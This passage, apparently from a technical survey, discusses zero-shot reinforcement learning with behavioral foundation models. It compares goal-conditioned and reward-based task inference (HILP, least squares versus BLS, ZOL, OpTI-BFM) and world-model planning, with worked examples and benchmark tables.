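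In a one-dimensional version of one of their tests, the next state is $s' = s + a + c$ and the reward is $s' c$. In the context $c = 0.3$, an agent at 0.2 takes the action 0.5, lands on 1.0 and earns a reward of 0.3. From this transition, the method predicts that in the context 0.4 the next state would be 1.1, which is exact, and the reward would be $0.3 + 0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.43$. The true reward is 0.44. For the context 0.5, it predicts a reward of 0.56, and the true reward is 0.60. Doubling the change in context from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the error in the reward, from 0.01 to 0.04.

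Chapman and colleagues prove that, for smooth dynamics and rewards, the error in the value function also grows with the square of the distance. They measured this rate directly in a small grid where the agent sometimes slips. On simulated control tasks, the method mostly matched an agent trained on real data from nearby contexts. A simulated cheetah performed nearly as well at target speeds between 0 and 2 as at its training speed, but above 2.6 ordinary training did better. The method needs an observed context and known derivatives. It can adjust for slightly stronger gravity but not for a moved doorway, because a layout changes in discrete steps and so has no derivative.

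If nobody supplies the context, the agent has to infer it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* explains why plain FB fails in its mazes, whose random layout the agent cannot see. FB averages the futures that follow the same step in different layouts, and the resulting policy can be poor in every layout, including those in the training data. The paper adds a transformer that summarises a short recording from the current maze, without rewards, as a vector, which the forward network takes as an extra input. Giving the vector to the backward network as well made the results worse. A second version also draws the training task vectors from around this vector, so that policies for different layouts occupy different regions. The two versions earned up to twice the return of the baselines, including on layouts and wind directions that were not in training. Both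 are zero-shot with respect to the reward, but the agent must first explore the new environment briefly.

Missing information harms the two FB networks in different ways. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) added noise to the observations of a simulated walker. Noise in the backward network's input made the agent misidentify the task, while noise in the input to the forward network and the policy made it misidentify its state. To address this, Jeen gave the networks a memory of recent observations and actions.

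### Planning with a world model

A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An agent with a world model can simulate many action sequences, score each one and carry out the best. It accepts any reward that a program can compute from the predicted states, including the 104 unrelated rewards of Task C. For Task D, the program can check whether the predicted route visits $x$ before $y$, so the state needs no extra entry. Planning has no reward error, and its losses come from an inaccurate model and an incomplete search.

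Di Ventura and colleagues do not count planning as zero-shot, because it constructs behaviour that training did not already produce. Planning also takes a lot of computation. In *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the planner tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds before acting. Each sequence took five model predictions, so planning the next 25 steps took 45,000 predictions. A contextual policy needs one pass through its network per step. The planner also looked only 25 steps ahead, so a reward the agent could first collect on step 26 would not affect its choice.

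A planner depends on predictions for actions that the recorded agent did not take. In *AnyGoal*, Nam and colleagues test these predictions by training world models on expert recordings of one task and evaluating them on other tasks in the same environment. The new tasks involve familiar positions and actions, but in combinations that are rare in the recordings. For example, the expert in Push-T pushes a T-shaped block into place, while the agent in Avoid-T only has to move to a corner without touching the block.

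The table gives planning success in percent for three models that work from images and one that receives the exact state.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor model | DINO-WM | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| Stack one T on another | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Push the T away from its target | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
| Insert a peg (training) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
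| Move round the box, avoiding the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 92 |
| Pull the peg out | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Move a cube (training) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 30 |
| Move the gripper only | 7 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| Grip the cube by its edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 19 |

Nam and colleagues trace part of the failure to the recordings. When the expert in Push-T is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the next image well without using the action, and a planner that relies on such a model can barely distinguish moving towards the block from moving away. Consistent with this, the models' predictions changed less when the action changed in regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform.

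With the exact state, the new tasks without contact were no harder than the training tasks, so LeWorldModel and DINO-WM collapse on Avoid-T mainly because of perception. The sensorimotor model, however, kept its success rate on every task without contact. It is trained partly to recover the action from two successive images, which forces it to represent what the action changes. Tasks with contact were harder even with the exact state.

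Prediction error was a poor predictor of success rate. On Avoid-T, LeWorldModel's error rose by only 42%, but its success rate fell from 85% to 27%. On the stacking task, the exact-state model's error rose 476-fold from a tiny base, but its success rate fell only from 93% to 71%. Every test gave the planner a goal state to reach, so *AnyGoal* measures how well planning works with new goals but does not test planning's main advantage, the freedom to use any computable reward.

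## The same new task given as a goal and as a reward

The methods compared so far differ in their networks and data as well as their contexts, so their scores rarely show how much the context matters. Goals allow a more direct test because any goal can also be written as a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. The same agent can then be given a held-out task in either form, provided its features suit both.

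### Features whose distances match travel time

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, designed such features. Their method, HILP, learns an encoder $\phi$ that places every state at a point in space. The straight-line distance between two points should equal the smallest number of steps between the two states:

$$d^*(s, g) = \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

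The encoder trains as a goal-conditioned value function of the fixed form $-\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert$, with relabelled goals and the lopsided loss. A policy $\pi_z$ then trains on random vectors $z$ of length 1, with the reward

$$r_z(s, s') = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

The agent gets the most reward by moving as far as it can in the direction $z$. At test time, it can find $z$ in two ways.

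- Given a goal, it takes the direction from its present point to the goal's point, $\phi(g) - \phi(s)$, scaled to length 1. It recomputes this direction at every step.
- Given reward samples, it treats $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ as a vector of basic features and finds $z$ by least squares. The vector then stays fixed for the whole episode.

The difference matters even in a corridor of nine cells, whose exact encoding is a straight line. Suppose the goal is the middle cell. If an agent at the left end is given the goal, it gets a vector pointing right and walks to the middle cell. In the reward version, a step into the middle cell has the feature $+1$ from the left and $-1$ from the right, and both steps earn a reward of 1. If the data contain equal numbers of each step, their contributions cancel and least squares returns $z = 0$.

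In most environments, no encoding makes the straight-line distance between every two states equal the number of steps between them. In a 2 × 2 block of open cells, neighbours are 1 step apart and opposite cells are 2 apart. Two opposite cells would each have to lie midway between the other two, which would put them at the same point instead of 2 apart. Even the best encoding gets at least one distance wrong by 0.24 steps, and for the corners of a room five cells wide the largest error is at least 0.97. Park and colleagues prove that following the goal's direction is optimal if four times the largest distance error, plus the error in the policy's movements, is below 1. The five-cell room fails this condition, though a policy can still do well without meeting it. Straight-line distance is also the same in both directions, whereas knocking an object off a table takes less time than putting it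 back.

The approximation was good enough to be useful. On ExORL's reward tasks, HILP had the best overall score of nine methods, and it usually worked best with 25 to 64 dimensions. On goals in D4RL's large ant maze, it succeeded in 46% to 49% of attempts, against 56% for GCIQL, a dedicated goal-conditioned method. In a still larger maze, HILP succeeded in about 22% of attempts and GCIQL in about 41%. Adding a planner that picks recorded states as halfway points raised HILP's success rate to between 51% and 65% in these mazes, but the method is then no longer strictly zero-shot.

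### OGBench with a goal, with rewards and with corrected inference

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* uses HILP to compare the two kinds of context on nine OGBench datasets, with three training seeds. One policy receives the goal state, and the other receives a task vector computed from 10,000 recorded, reward-labelled transitions, either by least squares or by the paper's own method, BLS.

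On average, the policy given the goal succeeded in 37.7% of attempts. Of the two ways of using rewards, least squares averaged 31.1% and BLS 39.1% (see table).

| Dataset | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze, long trips | 74.3 | 87.7 |
| Large ant maze, long trips | 49.2 | 63.7 |
| Medium ant maze, fragments | 26.3 | 31.3 |
| Large ant maze, fragments | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Medium ant maze, noisy exploration | 2.4 | 6.7 |
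| One cube | 84.5 | 82.0 |
| Two cubes | 2.8 | 25.6 |
| Scene with several objects | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Puzzle, 3×3 buttons | 2.4 | 4.5 |

The two-cube task accounts for nearly a third of the total gain from BLS. The policy given the goal still did better than BLS on that task and on the scene task, while BLS was strong on several of the mazes. With three seeds, the averages for the two methods are too close to tell which is better.

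Both policies use HILP, but the goal-conditioned one was trained separately on its own objective, so the 6.6-point gap between the goal and least squares reflects differences in both context and training. HILP is also far from the strongest method for reaching goals, as the earlier results for Jeon and Lee's recursive method on the 3×3 puzzle show.

A second experiment in the same paper tests FB-CPR, the method behind the Meta Motivo humanoid, on 50 goal poses. The policy reached 50.0% of them when the task vector was the backward features of the pose. It reached 14.4% when the vector was fitted by least squares, on 50,000 recorded states, to a reward for being close to the pose. The networks and poses were the same in both cases, so the whole drop comes from how the agent computed the vector.

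### Why least squares can rank the goal second

The vector with the smallest squared error can produce the wrong behaviour. This can happen in a dataset with one goal state that has a reward of 1 and ten other states that have a reward of 0, nine of them identical.

| State | Copies | Features | True reward | Score with (0.18, 0.08) | Score with (0.3, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
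| Decoy | 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| Common state | 9 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

No vector can fit all the rewards, because the goal's features equal half the decoy's features plus all of the common state's, so a vector that scores those two states 0 must also score the goal 0. Least squares gives about $(0.18, 0.08)$, which scores the decoy above the goal. If the agent can stay in either the goal or the decoy, the resulting policy stays in the decoy and gets no reward. The vector $(0.3, 0.6)$ ranks the goal first, but its total squared error is 3.61 instead of 0.73, because it predicts 0.6 for every state that should get 0.

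With $k$ copies of the common state, the least-squares vector is proportional to $(k, 4)$, so the goal scores $k + 4$ and the decoy $2k$ on the same scale. Least squares therefore ranks the goal first with up to three copies, ties the two at four, and ranks the decoy first from five on. Adding copies changes only the share of an irrelevant state in the data, not the task.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* gives a larger example with states spread over a ring, where the data are dense near the inner edge and sparse further out. For rewards shaped like a cross, a square and two circles, standard FB inference recovered only blurs that fitted the dense region. The same FB networks recovered the shapes when the paper's method chose the vector.

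Adding features does not reliably help. On the medium ant maze with long trips, HILP with least squares succeeded in 74.3% of attempts with 50 features, 59.2% with 100, 25.3% with 200 and 9.2% with 500, all with the same number of labelled samples. BLS succeeded in 79.6% to 87.7% of attempts over that range, so the larger policy families still contained good policies for these goals, but least squares failed to find them.

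One possible reason is that many of the extra features hardly vary. If one feature ranges from −1 to 1 and another from −0.01 to 0.01, the second needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same effect on the predicted reward. Once the weight vector is scaled to a fixed length, it may point almost entirely along features that barely change as the agent moves, so the policy has little to pursue. The dimension experiment does not test this explanation.

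### A loss that pushes the goal above the rest

BLS rests on a bound for the return the agent loses by optimising a predicted reward $\hat r$ instead of the true reward $r$:

$$V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}} \leq \lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \, \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the error in the predicted reward, and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the discounted visits of the two policies. With a discount of 0.95, $\lVert \Delta M \rVert_1$ is at most 40, which gives the earlier bound of 40 times the largest reward error. But if both policies visit the same states, the loss is zero however wrong the predicted rewards are.

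The best policy's visits are unknown, so BLS uses the order of the rewards as a substitute. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$, starts from the least-squares vector and lowers

$$\log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(\phi(s)^\top z - \phi(s)^\top z_{\text{LS}}\right)^2\right]$$

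The first two terms are the margin loss. The exponentials give most weight to the lowest-scoring states in $G$ and the highest-scoring states in $N$, which are the most likely to be in the wrong order. In the small dataset, the margin loss is 2.15 for the least-squares vector and 2.00 for $(0.3, 0.6)$. Lengthening a vector that already ranks the goal first would keep lowering the loss, so BLS rescales the vector to length 1 after each update.

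The last term, the trust region, keeps the predicted rewards near those of least squares. Before any rescaling, it equals the squared error that the new vector adds on the same samples. The weight $\lambda$ therefore sets how much accuracy BLS gives up for a better order. The 500 updates take about a second.

An agent can behave wrongly even when its predicted rewards are in the right order. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.9 at the goal, 0.6 in the agent's current cell and 0.1 in the cells between them. If the goal is 12 moves away, staying put is worth 12.0 and walking there 11.1, so the agent stays. The paper describes the link between reward order and visits as an empirical observation, not a theorem.

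BLS raised the OGBench average for all five kinds of features tested with state variables. The gains ranged from 2.5 points to 12.7 points for TD-JEPA, which rose from 32.6% to 45.3%. BLS has an adjustable parameter, $\lambda$, that plain least squares lacks. It used one fixed value of $\lambda$ per representation, between 0.3 and 10.

Gains are usually smaller when most states have some reward. BLS then puts the top 5% of states in $G$ and stays closer to least squares. On 20 simulated control tasks, the average return rose from 563 to 619, and 18 tasks improved. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from eight tasks in which a point moves around a maze. In five of those, the point has to reach a corner, which is much like a goal. On the other 12 tasks, which involve walking, running and jumping, the average rose by about 4%.

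BLS helped the humanoid more. Over five trained models and 45 reward tasks, it raised the return from 50% to 65% of an expert's when it started from least squares. Tirinzoni and colleagues' weighting by $e^{10r}$ reached 61% without BLS, because it also emphasises high-reward states, and BLS raised that to 70%.

### Weighting the data by where the policy goes

ZOL, the method in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, corrects for the data in another way. For any task vector, the FB networks already give an estimate of how much more often the policy visits a state than the data do:

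$$w_z(s) \approx (1 - \gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[F(s_0, \pi_z(s_0), z)\right]^\top B(s)$$

A state that makes up 1% of the data gets a weight of 10 if the policy would spend 10% of its time there. ZOL estimates the policy's return by averaging the labelled rewards with these weights, then adjusts $z$ to raise the estimate. Penalties limit how much the weights vary and how far $z$ moves from its starting point. The search needs starting states and labelled recorded states, but no new episodes. Like FB's own inference, ZOL cannot find a reward in a state missing from the data.

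In the paper's own tests, ZOL raised FB's average return on ExORL from 593 to 627 and its OGBench success rate from 45% to 47%. On the nine OGBench datasets used to test BLS, ZOL averaged 40.2%, about the same as least squares at 40.8%. It raised the success rate on the scene task from 7.6% to 33.5% but lowered it on the large ant maze with long trips from 52.4% to 41.5%.

### Finding the task by acting

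All these methods need labelled states before the agent acts. That is impossible if the reward is a person's reaction, which the agent learns only by doing something. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the agent start with no labels and receive one reward per step. Their method, OpTI-BFM, fits a least-squares estimate $\hat z$ to the rewards so far and picks the vector with the highest optimistic value:

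$$z_t = \arg\max_z\; \psi(s_t, z)^\top \hat z + \beta \sqrt{\psi(s_t, z)^\top V^{-1} \psi(s_t, z)}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top$$

The second term is large for policies that would collect features the agent has rarely seen. In Task B, red is worth 1 and blue is worth −1, but the agent knows neither value. In the earlier layout, the blue-seeking policy has $\psi = (0, 18.05)$ and the red-seeking policy has $\psi = (12.60, 0)$. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$ and no data, they score 18.05 and 12.60, so the agent follows the blue-seeking policy. After ten steps on blue, the estimated weight for blue is −0.91 and its uncertainty has shrunk. At the start of the next episode, the blue-seeking policy scores −10.97 and the red-seeking policy still scores 12.60, so the agent switches to the red-seeking one.

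Rupf and colleagues prove that the total return lost over $n$ episodes grows roughly as $d\sqrt{n}$, so the average loss per episode halves when $n$ quadruples. The proof assumes that the successor features are exact, that rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that the agent chooses one vector per episode. If the features miss part of the reward, the bound also contains a loss that does not shrink with more episodes.

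Within five episodes, or 5,000 labels, OpTI-BFM matched an FB agent given 50,000 labelled states on 12 walker, cheetah and quadruped tasks. When OpTI-BFM could choose which steps to have labelled, easier tasks needed about a tenth as many labels but more episodes. In an ant maze, where Rupf and colleagues had enlarged the goal area and made the task to stay there, OpTI-BFM explored until it found the goal and came close to the FB agent's performance in a handful of episodes. The FB agent also uses a least-squares vector, so matching it does not rule out the errors that BLS corrects. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* arrives at almost the same rule as OpTI-BFM and tests it on a 9 × 9 grid.

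*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that start from the least-squares vector $z$ and improve it through practice. ReLA trains a small extra value network for the part of the reward that the features miss and adjusts $z$ to raise the corrected value. LoLA tries several vectors near the current one from the same state, following each for a fixed number of steps. It estimates the rest of the return from the successor features and moves towards the vectors that did best. Restarting from the same state is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a physical robot.

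Sikchi and colleagues report gains of 10% to 40% over zero-shot performance within a few tens of episodes, across 64 tasks and four kinds of pretrained model. The gains show that the policy families contained better policies than the ones least squares had selected.

| Method | Reward labels | New episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal state as context | none | none |
| Least squares and BLS | 10,000, or 50,000 for the humanoid | none |
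| ZOL | labelled recorded states, from a buffer of about 500,000 for the humanoid | none |
| OpTI-BFM | one per step, about 5,000 in all | 5 |
| ReLA and LoLA | those for the first vector, then one per step | a few tens, up to 300 in full runs |

With only 20 episodes of practice per task, ReLA and LoLA did not help on OGBench. Averaged over five kinds of features, least squares succeeded in 28.7% of attempts, LoLA in 27.7%, ReLA in 20.8% and BLS, which had no practice, in 35.1%. Twenty episodes is far fewer than the 300 in Sikchi and colleagues' runs, and OGBench gives a reward only at the goal, so an agent whose first vector points the wrong way may finish all 20 without receiving a reward.
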